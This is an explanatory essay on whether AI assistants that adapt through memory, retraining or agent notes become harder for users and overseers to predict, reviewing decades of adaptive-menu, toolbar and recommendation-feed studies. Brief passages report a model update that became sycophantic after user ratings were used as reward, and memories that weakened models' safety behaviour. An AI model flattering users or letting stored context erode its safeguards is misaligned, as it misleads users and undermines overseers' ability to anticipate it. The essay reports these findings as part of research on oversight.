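# Does adapting to user feedback make AI assistants harder to anticipate and oversee?

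## What it means for an assistant to adapt and to be predictable

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing from enormous amounts of text. Many assistants change with use. They learn a person's preferences, keep facts from earlier conversations, or receive updates that their developer has trained on users' ratings. These changes may help an assistant serve people better, but they may also make it harder to anticipate, both for its users and for the people responsible for its behaviour. The same worry arose decades ago about menus and web browsers that changed with use, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

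### Who controls the change

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) sorts interfaces by whether they change during use and, if so, by who controls the change. A static system does not change during use. An adaptive system changes itself, as when a phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary. An adaptable system changes only when the user changes it, like a home screen whose icons move only when the owner drags them. In a mixed-initiative system, the user and the system share control, as when a calendar proposes a weekly meeting and adds it only if the user accepts. Users of Microsoft Office 2000 could turn off or reset its self-adjusting menus, but this did not make the menus adaptable, because users could not see or correct the software's inferences about them.

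Control over change also doesn't determine how predictable a system is. A list of recently opened files rearranges itself all day, but its rule is easy to work out. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, therefore treat frequency of change and predictability as separate properties, though they expect interfaces that change less often to usually be easier to predict.

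### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes at two conferences that year. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. He wanted predictable systems because people who can foresee what their actions will do are willing to take responsibility for them. His companion paper, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, says that a surprising change makes the user stop to see what has happened. The user may then be unable to interpret the change, predict the next one or restore the earlier state. He allowed that asking permission first would help, but asking also interrupts the user.

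Maes was building software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests, track changes in them, and act without waiting for a command. She argued that people would have to delegate because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, its new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of was growing. One of her group's agents haggled over second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out until the last weeks. She compared using such an agent to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gives up control over the details and does not mind as long as the job turns out reasonably well.

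Maes and Shneiderman each made concessions. Maes agreed that an agent needs a good conventional interface beside it, and that users must be able to understand the agent and bypass it. She had also kept to tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptation below the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts itself to the temperature while the pedal works the same way. Eric Horvitz then proposed a mixed-initiative approach, which combines automated services with direct manipulation, and tried it in a scheduling program called Lookout. The dispute continued, and eleven years after the debate Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock (2008) still described AI enthusiasts confronting sceptical interface researchers.

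Shneiderman's engine is a good test for any adaptive product, and language-model assistants do badly on it. A car has a pedal between the driver and the adapting parts, but an assistant's answer comes straight from the part that adapts, so a change there can show in any sentence the user reads. Shneiderman and Maes also both had in mind one person supervising one agent, and their debate said little about anyone except the user. Shneiderman complained that a conference on agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics, and Maes replied that people should take responsibility for the agents they delegate to.

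### Four routes from feedback to changed behaviour

A language-model assistant can store a change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or in text and files that the model uses as it works. User feedback reaches these two places by four routes.

| Route | What changes | For whom | How fast | Inspecting and undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Text: the messages so far | The person in that conversation | At once | The user can reread the exchange and start a new one |
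| Stored memory about the user | Text: saved facts and summaries | That user, in later conversations | From one conversation to the next | The user can see and delete part of it |
| Retraining a shared model | Weights | Everyone who uses the model | With each release, from months apart to a few hours | Nobody can read the change directly; the developer can restore an earlier version |
| An agent's own notes and tools | Text and program code | Whoever the agent works for next | During or after a task | Someone with access can read and delete the files |

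The model reads the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so a request like "Shorter, please" affects later answers without altering the model. The effect may wear off. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what AI companions report about themselves, cites earlier work in which personas set by a developer's opening instructions weakened during a dialogue.

Memory carries text across conversations by storing facts or summaries and adding them to the model's later inputs. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has two kinds. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but details from past chats can change because ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful to remember, according to OpenAI's help pages. A background process known as "dreaming" selects these details, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The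 second kind is plainly adaptive, while the first gives the user more control. If a user turns off the reference to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. Deleting a chat doesn't delete any saved memory from it.

In retraining, the developer pools feedback from many people to change the one model they all share, so one person's bad rating can affect everyone's assistant. Retraining produces a new checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. Any of the four routes can produce a silent change, meaning one that the people it affects don't hear about when it happens, but only retraining can do so for all users at once.

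Training on feedback requires a reward signal, which is a score that training pushes a model to increase. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach the company's models, and an April 2025 update made those ratings an additional reward signal. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer when they read it. That is usually a fair sign of a good answer, but the training process uses no information about the answer's quality beyond the score.

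The fourth route is specific to agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. An agent may save notes on what worked, or a small program to reuse, and load them the next time. These files are easier to read than weights, but a reader still has to find out which ones the agent used. *Where the Evidence Lives* points out that model cards and system cards, the documents in which developers describe their models and tests, have no place to record whether these mechanisms ran after the agent was deployed. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, because its instructions and training shape how it describes itself even before it loads any memory. The audit used runtime records instead.

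### Predictable to whom

Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do with a given input. It depends on the person as well as the system, so an assistant can be easier for its user to predict than for its overseer. An overseer is anyone responsible for a system's behaviour towards others, such as a developer's safety staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator.

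Adapting to a user can make an assistant easier for that user to predict but harder for an outside evaluator. Suppose a man has planned his meals with an assistant for a year, and it has stored that he cannot eat gluten, cooks for two and gives up on recipes that take more than half an hour. When he asks what to make tonight, he has a good idea of what it will suggest. An evaluator who asks the same question from a new account gets an ordinary pasta dish, and could not have predicted his answer from hers.

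The gap is harmless with recipes, but it can also hide a safety problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless long-term memories biased how models read a user's intent and substantially degraded the models' safety, across several models and agent designs. An evaluator who tested the same models without memories would have recorded the safer behaviour. The experiments used single-turn harmful requests to conversational agents without tools, so they don't show how large the effect is over long use or when an agent can act.

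Giving an evaluator the user's history may not be enough for it to judge whether an assistant adapted correctly. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI evaluators on 403 scenarios in which something known about a user should either carry over to a new request or cease to apply. Even with the full dialogue history, the evaluators had limited success at spotting responses that got this wrong. They often noticed a problem but mistook a failure to apply a preference for the misuse of one, and highlighting the relevant passages helped only slightly. The study tested AI evaluators on planted errors. Human reviewers might do better, but they would have to read a great deal for each user they checked.

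Retraining can instead make an assistant more predictable to its developer than to its users. The developer's staff know that a new checkpoint exists and have tested it, while a user who spent months learning the old one discovers the change when the assistant does something unexpected. With agents, the same person can be both user and overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and observes that agents which ask their users for approval as they work turn those users into overseers. Such a user can know that an agent will do what they like without being able to foresee what it will do to someone else's files.

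### Measuring predictability

The direct way to measure predictability is to show people inputs, ask them to predict the system's outputs, and compare their share of correct predictions with the share expected from guessing. When participants also get an explanation of the system, researchers call this simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

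*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,250 people each saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of how it worked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would score 50%. They averaged 85% on algorithms whose underlying concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and was applied the same way by the person and the algorithm. They averaged 54% on the rest. Technical complexity mattered little. People could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but did poorly with a simple count of commas. On this evidence, an assistant that has learned that a user likes short answers could remain easy to predict, while one that combines dozens of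 faint signals about her probably would not.

People can predict a system's behavior well without understanding it. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Their models happened to correlate with the rule. Such models predict well only while that correlation holds, so they are unreliable for a system that changes.

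Explanations can make people much more confident in their forecasts of a model's behavior without making those forecasts much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and asked how it would answer a related question. When people also saw the model's own explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants dropped a correct forecast because a persuasive detail in the explanation misled them. The study is small, but the gap between the gains in confidence and accuracy is wide enough to show why a survey of trust cannot replace a forecasting test. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, also cites work in which persuasive explanations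 led people to rely on a system too much or trust it too little.

Human forecasts are slow to collect, so researchers often use a second language model as the forecaster. Hong and Roth's AI judge agreed with the human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. A score from an AI forecaster therefore measures how predictable the system is to that forecaster, and may be a poor guide to how predictable it is to a person. Both experiments also tested systems that did not change. A forecasting score for an adaptive assistant applies only to the version tested, so the test needs repeating after each change, when people may still be working from an outdated mental model.

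Accuracy is also separate from predictability. A clock that runs exactly ten minutes slow is predictable but always wrong, and someone who can forecast an assistant's answer may still fail at error detection, which is noticing that a particular output is wrong before acting on it. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) defined the two separately. An adaptive toolbar is predictable if it follows a strategy that users can easily model in their heads, and accurate to the extent that it contains the button they need. The researchers didn't measure predictability explicitly because they feared this would change how people worked. Instead, they compared toolbars that changed according to an obvious rule with toolbars that changed at random. Both predictability and accuracy raised people's sense of control, but only accuracy made them faster.

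## Menus that rearrange themselves

Menus are convenient for studying adaptation because a researcher can tell people which command to find, check whether the software has made it easy to reach, and time them.

### The short menus of Office 2000

By the late 1990s Microsoft's Office programs had so many commands that the computer press called the programs bloated. Microsoft responded in Office 2000 with short menus that showed only the most popular commands. To see the rest, the user clicked an arrow at the bottom or left the mouse over the menu for a few seconds. A command chosen from the long menu appeared in the short one the next time the menu opened, and a command that went unused for long enough was removed from the short menu.

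Users could not view or edit the software's record of their habits, so someone who kept losing one command could not correct just the inference that caused the problem. Resetting the record also erased the correct inferences.

Jensen Harris, who worked on the interface that replaced these menus, argued in Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)* that they had made Office more complicated. He wrote that no default short menu suited everyone, because people used a far wider range of commands than conventional wisdom held. Anyone whose command was missing had to read the menu twice, because the hidden commands reappeared among the visible ones instead of below them. The rule for promoting commands was also imperfect, and its mistakes seemed random to people, who would see a command in one place and find it gone two days later. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Office,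 calls the menus a failure in *A Tour of “Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past”*, a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. He recalls his team wondering whether an automatic feature that guessed wrong once in a hundred times would seem always wrong to the user.

Harris wrote that most customers, especially companies, turned the menus off, but he gave no figures and was promoting the replacement at the time. In January 2006 he announced in Microsoft's *The End of Personalized Menus* that the next Office would have the menus off by default. One reader replied that the vast majority of users had no idea they could turn them off. Harris and the reader could both be right if IT departments turned the menus off for their staff.

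Those departments had their own reason to dislike the menus. Support staff are responsible for software that other people use, which makes them overseers in a modest way, and with adaptive menus a caller's copy of Word might not match the one on the technician's screen. Another reader imagined a technician telling a caller to pick the seventh item when her menu has only six. The caller may know her own menu perfectly even though the technician can't tell what is on it. This is an anecdote, and the experiments on menus tested only the person using them, not whether a second person could predict what that user would see.

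An experiment supported Harris's complaint about lost positions. Fischer and Schwan (2008), in *Adaptively shortened pull down menus*, gave 31 people a standard menu, a menu shortened in Microsoft's manner, and a "gapped" menu designed to separate the effect of displacing commands from the effect of showing fewer. People were faster and made fewer errors with the standard menu than with the shortened one. Their speed with the gapped menu fell between the two, even though the mouse had to travel further than in the shortened menu. Displacement itself therefore slowed people down, presumably because they looked first where the command used to be.

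### Three split menus

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, tested whether menus save time by keeping the most-used items at the top. The 63 participants did 12 tasks with these changing menus and 12 with fixed ones. Those who began with the changing menus were slower on their first 12 tasks than those who began with fixed menus. The difference disappeared in the second set, but 81% of participants preferred the fixed menus.

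Five years later, Shneiderman had better results with a menu that he reorganised by frequency and then left unchanged. In *Split Menus*, Sears and Shneiderman put a few popular items in a separate section at the top. This cut selection times by 17% to 58% in two field studies, depending on the site and the menu.

Findlater and McGrenere reused the split menu to compare three ways of choosing the items in its top section. Each of their 27 participants, all students, used all three versions within an hour. In the static version, the researchers chose four items, which stayed fixed. In the adaptable version, the section started empty, and students could move up to four items into it by clicking arrows. In the adaptive version, the software kept four items there and changed them based on what the student selected.

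The adaptive rule reserved two of the four places in the top section for items chosen often and two for items chosen recently. If the student picked something already in the top section, nothing moved. If the student picked something from below, it moved up as a recent item. To make room, the software compared the older of the two recent items with the less used of the two frequent ones, and usually moved down whichever the student had chosen fewer times. Suppose a student picks Page Setup from the lower section when the older recent item is Open, used 5 times, and the less used frequent item is Print, used 40 times. Open moves down. If the student had used Open 45 times, Print would have moved down instead and Open would have become a frequent item. The researchers wanted the most predictable rule they could build from frequency and recency, the two factors in Microsoft's own rule. Even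 so, a student would have had to keep a running count of every item to predict the next change.

To make the task realistic, the researchers took 20 weeks of records from an administrative assistant's use of Word and disguised the commands. New in the File menu, for example, became Paris in a menu of cities. A prompt named each item to select. With each version, students made the same 200 selections twice, representing about four weeks of the assistant's work with those menus each time. The researchers compared times on the second run. Students could customise the adaptable version only in the break between the runs.

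| | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time for 200 selections | 307 seconds | 319 seconds | 332 seconds |
| Mean number of errors | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Students who preferred it overall | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Students who thought it most efficient | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Students who found it most frustrating | 10 | 1 | 15 |

Students were slower with the adaptive menu than with the static one, whichever version they used first. The 25-second gap was small, about an eighth of a second per selection, but consistent. Students made almost the same number of errors with all three versions.

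The static menu was unusually good. The researchers knew in advance what the students would select, so they could fill its top section with the four most frequent items in each menu, which a designer could hardly do for a real user. In the first run, nobody had customised the adaptable menu yet, so it worked like a plain Word menu. Students took 411 seconds with it, compared with 354 for the adaptive menu and 327 for the static one. The adaptive menu took about 14% less time than the plain one, although Findlater and McGrenere reported no statistical test of that difference. The adaptive menu also had the advantage of opening with the same four ideal items as the static menu. To some extent, the experiment measured the effect of repeatedly changing a menu that was already right.

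The order in which students used the menus mattered most for the adaptable menu. Students who had already used one of the others were faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, and about as fast as with the static one. Students who used the adaptable menu first were 42 seconds slower with it than with the static menu. This gap was due to five students who did not customise properly. Four of them had started with the adaptable menu, so they had not yet seen how a good top section could help them. The times for the 22 students who did customise were 301 seconds with the adaptable menu and 302 with the static one. Easy controls were not enough to get everyone to customise, and seeing an example first seems to have helped.

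Customising also took an average of 142 seconds, which the comparison left out. The students who customised then finished 26 seconds faster than with the adaptive menu, in a run that represented four weeks of work. At that rate, they would need about five months to make up the time spent customising. People may still think it worthwhile. Sixteen students thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, although it was no faster than the static one, and only one found it the most frustrating.

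Twice as many students preferred the adaptive menu overall as preferred the static one, though the group was too small for this difference to be reliable. Students also named the adaptive menu most often as frustrating. Some liked it because it was fast before they had learned where things were, while six complained that it was inconsistent. These reactions are compatible, because moving an item hardly affects someone who never knew where it was.

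### Accuracy against predictability

Findlater and McGrenere's result could mean that people need menus they can predict, or only that this adaptive menu was not accurate enough to be worth the disruption. In 2008 Gajos and colleagues varied predictability and accuracy separately. They added a toolbar to a version of Word and copied onto it buttons that were otherwise inside menus, leaving the originals in place. The toolbar held eight buttons, at most one of which changed after each click, and it was so far from the originals that people had to look across the screen to check it. In each of four conditions, 23 people who had used Office-style programs clicked 60 buttons, one after another.

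The predictable toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. The random one changed without a pattern, which the researchers intended as a worst-case imitation of a machine-learning system whose behavior nobody can follow. They scripted the task so that each toolbar contained the needed button 50% of the time in one condition and 70% in another. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Random, 50% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
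|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 196 seconds | 199 seconds | 176 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| "Predictable" | 2.41 | 3.82 | 3.00 | 4.43 |
| Knew when it would have the button | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |

Greater accuracy saved about 20 seconds and led people to use the toolbar more, which predictability did not reliably do. The two properties raised people's sense of control by similar amounts. The rating was 3.19 for the random toolbar that was right half the time, and it rose to 4.41 when the researchers made that toolbar predictable and to 4.27 when they made it more accurate instead.

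A designer may have to choose between a simple rule that is often wrong and an obscure one that is more often right. The closest comparison here is between the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy and the random one at 70%. People finished in 199 seconds with the predictable toolbar and 176 with the random one. They recognised that the random toolbar was less predictable but found it more useful and less frustrating, and they felt about equally in control of both. The researchers had expected predictability to affect satisfaction and use of the toolbar more than accuracy would. They concluded that machine learning was worth reconsidering for such interfaces.

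A gain of only 20 percentage points in accuracy outweighed the difference between an obvious rule and no rule. This is probably weaker evidence for favoring accuracy over predictability than it looks, because the predictable toolbar was less predictable in use than its rule suggests. Most participants could describe the rule correctly afterwards, yet on average they gave only 3.74 out of 7 to the statement that they knew when the toolbar would have what they needed. To know that, they would have had to remember the last eight different buttons they had clicked. Understanding a rule is easier than forecasting its results, and the experiment seems to have varied participants' understanding more than their ability to forecast.

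Eye-tracking suggests that the forecasting did improve a little. When participants checked the random toolbar, they failed to find their button 41% of the time, about the 40% expected by chance across the two accuracy levels. When they checked the predictable toolbar, they failed 34% of the time. Only 16 people took part in this extra session, so the difference may not be reliable.

Eleven of the 23 participants said without prompting that a random toolbar was confusing or unpredictable. In interviews, though, participants often assumed that it was trying to guess what they wanted or to help, when its changes followed no strategy. A user's explanation of why an adaptive system changed is therefore weak evidence that the user can predict the system, because people will give a reason even when there isn't one.

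Accuracy may have counted for so much because mistakes were easy to notice and work around. Participants knew which button they wanted, saw at once whether it was there, and could always go to the original. People often ask an assistant questions whose answers they don't know, so they can't check a reply at a glance, and accuracy may do less to make up for unpredictability.

Even in a simple list, wrong suggestions can make correct ones less useful. In 2005 Tsandilas and schraefel, in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find country names in lists of 50, with four or eight names highlighted. When the accuracy of the highlighting fell from 100% to 60%, the time people took to find correctly highlighted names rose from 2.3 to 2.7 seconds. Sometimes they overlooked a highlighted name and searched the entire list. The researchers attributed the delay to people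 relying less on the highlights. Nine of the 12 believed that the 60% version failed more than half the time, but the researchers had told them it had "low prediction accuracy", which may have influenced them. As far as the published account shows, participants in the toolbar experiment received no such hint, and their average estimates, 50% and 69%, were almost exact.

### Adapting without moving anything

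Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu moved each promoted item out of its usual place. In 2006 Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues tested whether this movement was the problem in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*. They built three adaptive versions of Word's toolbars. One copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place, a design the 2008 experiment later reused. Another moved buttons from pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which shifted the neighbouring buttons along. The third left everything in place and coloured the likely buttons magenta.

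In the first of two experiments, 26 people did fairly realistic work, such as completing a flowchart and editing a poster. Completion times varied too much to show whether any design was faster, but people rated the copying version above both the unchanged toolbars and the coloured ones. The moving version did not score reliably higher than the unchanged one. Some people liked having promoted buttons near their old positions, and others complained that everything else had shifted.

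Eight researchers then took part in a faster experiment in which they only had to find and click buttons. They were reliably faster with the copying version than with no adaptation, while the advantage of the moving version fell just short of significance. The moving version should have saved more clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. Gajos and colleagues concluded that theoretical savings are a poor predictor of how people will perform, and they attributed the copying version's success to its leaving the familiar parts of the screen unchanged. The direct comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the two adaptive versions did not differ reliably in speed.

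Copying also has a drawback, because people have to look in two places. Some participants in the second experiment found the extra toolbar of little use for that reason. Reviewing these results later, Findlater and Gajos noted that people had ignored helpful copies between 7% and 19% of the time. They call adaptation elective when the user can ignore it and mandatory when the user cannot. A copied button is elective, and is close to Shneiderman's example of a car engine that adapts while the pedal stays the same. By this definition, a chatbot's memory is mandatory while it is switched on, because the user sees only the adapted answer.

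The pace of change may matter as well as its form. Gajos and colleagues pointed out that split menus did well when Sears and Shneiderman rearranged them once per session and badly when Findlater and McGrenere rearranged them as often as every selection. They suspected that rapid change made the menus harder to predict. Familiarity could explain another conflicting result. In 1985 Saul Greenberg and Ian Witten had people look up names in a menu-driven telephone directory that kept restructuring itself to make popular entries quicker to reach, and people were faster with it than with a fixed one. The directory had more than a thousand entries, so nobody could have learned their positions well enough to be slowed down when they moved.

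*Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, 2009) describes a menu that adapts by changing when items appear while keeping them in place. When the 16-item menu opens, the three items that the software predicts the user will choose appear immediately, and the others fade in over half a second. After that, it looks like any other menu. The design relies on the fact that a sudden appearance draws the eye and a gradual one does not.

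The researchers tested it in two experiments with 24 people each. When the predictions were 79% accurate, people were faster than with a static menu in both experiments. At 50% accuracy, tested only in the first experiment, they were no slower overall. Wrong predictions still slowed people down, because the item they wanted was among those fading in, but correct predictions made up for it. A quarter-second fade did not make people faster overall. In the second experiment, neither did colouring the predicted items, yet 12 people liked the coloured menu best, compared with 8 for the fading menu and 4 for the static one. As with the adaptable menus of 2004, people's preferences would not have shown which version was fastest.

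### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

Short experiments are useful for isolating one property of an interface. Researchers can give every participant the same work and set the accuracy of the predictions exactly by fixing the sequence of selections. In ordinary use, a menu's accuracy would change along with its predictability and the tasks people were doing, so nobody could tell which change had caused an effect.

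The same control removes much of what a real user does. People prompted to click a particular button don't have to decide which command they need, and this can affect which design they favour. In the 2006 experiments, people doing realistic editing liked having all the buttons for a task together on the extra toolbar, while people clicking buttons as prompted saw no benefit in this and complained about the distance.

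An hour-long experiment also can't easily reproduce years of practice. Someone who has used the same menu for years can reach for a command almost without looking, so moving it disrupts them more than it would disrupt a student who has used it a few dozen times. Findlater and McGrenere's students made 400 selections with each version, about as many as the assistant whose records the study used made in eight weeks. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much moving commands disrupts experts, and how much a slowly adapting system could learn about one person.

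Adaptive menus have another drawback, which gets worse as they become more accurate. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which people who used highly accurate adaptive menus were less aware of the commands they had not needed. In a follow-up, high accuracy also hurt people's performance when they moved on to new tasks. A test that times people repeating the same selections would measure the gain in speed but not these effects.

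Laboratory participants also usually know that the interface is adapting. Findlater and McGrenere briefly described each menu before students used it, and the fading-menu experiments began with an explanation of why some items appeared first. Office users often had no such introduction. *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) followed 20 people for about six weeks as they did their own work in Word 2000. All had used it for at least a month before the study. For four weeks they had a version with menus they built themselves and a button for switching to the full set, then went back to Microsoft's adaptive menus for two weeks. When the researchers asked at the end how the adaptive menus worked, they had to tell seven of the 20 that the menus had been adapting to them.

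Thirteen of the 20 participants gave their top ranking to the version they had built themselves, and people felt less in control when they returned to the adaptive menus. The study is weaker than the laboratory work for comparing designs because everyone used the versions in the same order. Gajos and colleagues also objected in 2006 that the personal menus were much simpler than Microsoft's, so their popularity may have had little to do with adaptation.

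The finding about awareness doesn't depend on that comparison. The researchers had classed ten participants beforehand as "feature-shy", meaning that they disliked having many functions on screen, and ten as "feature-keen". Six of the seven people who didn't notice the adaptation were feature-shy. Only two of the feature-shy participants preferred adaptive menus to ordinary full ones, compared with seven of the feature-keen. McGrenere and colleagues took this as a sign that people are less satisfied with an adaptive program when they don't know it is adapting. With so few participants, it could equally be that people who dislike crowded menus pay less attention to them and have other reasons to be dissatisfied.

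## Recommendation feeds and the buttons meant to steer them

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as YouTube, TikTok or Facebook picks for each user. Office users could open the long menu to see what the short one left out, but people scrolling through a feed have no full list to compare it with, so it is harder for them to notice that the feed is adapting.

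### From a press to the next ranking

Large platforms usually build a feed in two stages. A retrieval model picks a few hundred candidates from an enormous collection, and a ranking model puts them in order. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, describe the retrieval model of a short-form content platform with billions of users. Most of them were engineers at Google. The model condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, s, and represents each item y by another list, v_y. The probability of recommending y is

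p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) / Σ exp(s · v_y′)

where the sum runs over every item in the collection. The more closely s and v_y match, the higher the probability. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For an item the user responded to well, the loss is −log p, which shrinks as the probability rises. For an item the user disliked or skipped, the engineers added −log(1 − p), which shrinks as the probability falls. A dislike therefore has two effects. It becomes part of that user's history, which changes s, and it becomes a training example, which changes the model for everyone.

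The ranking stage on X, formerly Twitter, predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The actions include liking it, replying, lingering over it, pressing "not interested" and blocking its author. According to Mintlify, a documentation site, the software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for actions such as blocking.

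Suppose a video platform ranks videos by a score that gives a weight of 2 to watching to the end and −20 to pressing "not interested". For one user, the model predicts a 60% chance that she will finish a cooking video and a 1% chance that she will reject it, so the video scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. A dog video scores 0.8. She then presses "not interested" on a different cooking video. The model lowers its prediction that she will finish the first one to 55% and raises its prediction that she will reject it to 3%, so its score drops to 0.5, below the dog video. A week later she watches a recipe to the end. The predictions change to 65% and 2%, and the cooking video ranks first again with a score of 0.9. She may have meant her press as an instruction, but the software only used it as evidence for predicting what she would watch or reject.

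Recommendation feeds learn mostly from behaviour that users may not think of as feedback. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) points out that people seldom press like or dislike on short-video feeds, so a skip is often the only response a platform can record. Watch time can also mislead, since *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that people sometimes flagged a video as unwanted after watching it for a long time.

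The user sees only the feed that results. If cooking videos become rarer after she presses the button, the press may be the reason, but she may also have skipped a few, or other people's behaviour may have changed the shared model. The platform may also have changed the weights, which most users would not notice. Platforms change them often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* To isolate the effect of her press, she would need to see the feed she would have had without it.

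Wang and colleagues also could not tell from their records how strongly the recommender responded to a dislike, because dislikes were mixed in with everything else people did. They simulated 2,000 users who each consumed 50 items, and compared what the model recommended after a user watched the last item for a long time, with and without disliking it. A retrieval model that made no use of dislikes did not respond at all, so any response had to come from later stages. Adding dislikes to the user's history cut similar recommendations by about 23%. Using them in training as well cut recommendations of similar content by 61% and of the same creator by 64%. The effect of the same button can therefore vary widely with a design choice that users cannot see.

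### Users who thought they saw everything

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. If they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or not visited often enough.

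The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with only the posts that had reached the feed. Many were surprised and some were angry. Misunderstanding how the software worked had led some participants to false beliefs about their friends. Seven had thought that certain friends didn't post, and others had concluded that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close.

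Participants were no more likely to know about the filter if they had used Facebook for more years or if it hid a larger share of posts from them. Those who knew had usually done something that exposed it, such as comparing how often different friends appeared in their feed. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached.

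Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered an email about what had changed. Twenty-five said they used Facebook differently, and 21 were trying to influence what it showed them. Some switched to the "Most Recent" setting, some became choosier about what they liked, and some visited a friend's page to bring that friend back into the feed. One stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Eslami and colleagues report that awareness strengthened people's overall feeling of control. They did not test whether the new tactics worked, and they had no control group, so they couldn't show that the demonstration caused the changes people described.

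### What the buttons do

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran a randomised experiment to measure how much control users have over YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four messages or did nothing. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the experiment had 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

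Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The table takes its rates from Tubefilter (2022) and its reductions from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, which reports them relative to the group whose button did nothing.

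| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The 39% overstates how often recommendations were unwanted, because for most of the study the assistants judged pairs that a model had selected to include many likely matches. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that, across all recommendations, the rate was about 2.3% in the group whose button did nothing. The comparison between buttons is more informative than the rates themselves.

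"Don't recommend channel" has the clearest stated purpose of the four buttons, and it mostly worked. About 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel when the button did nothing, compared with about 0.1% when it sent that request. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back to the channel themselves, but it doubted that this explained all the remaining recommendations.

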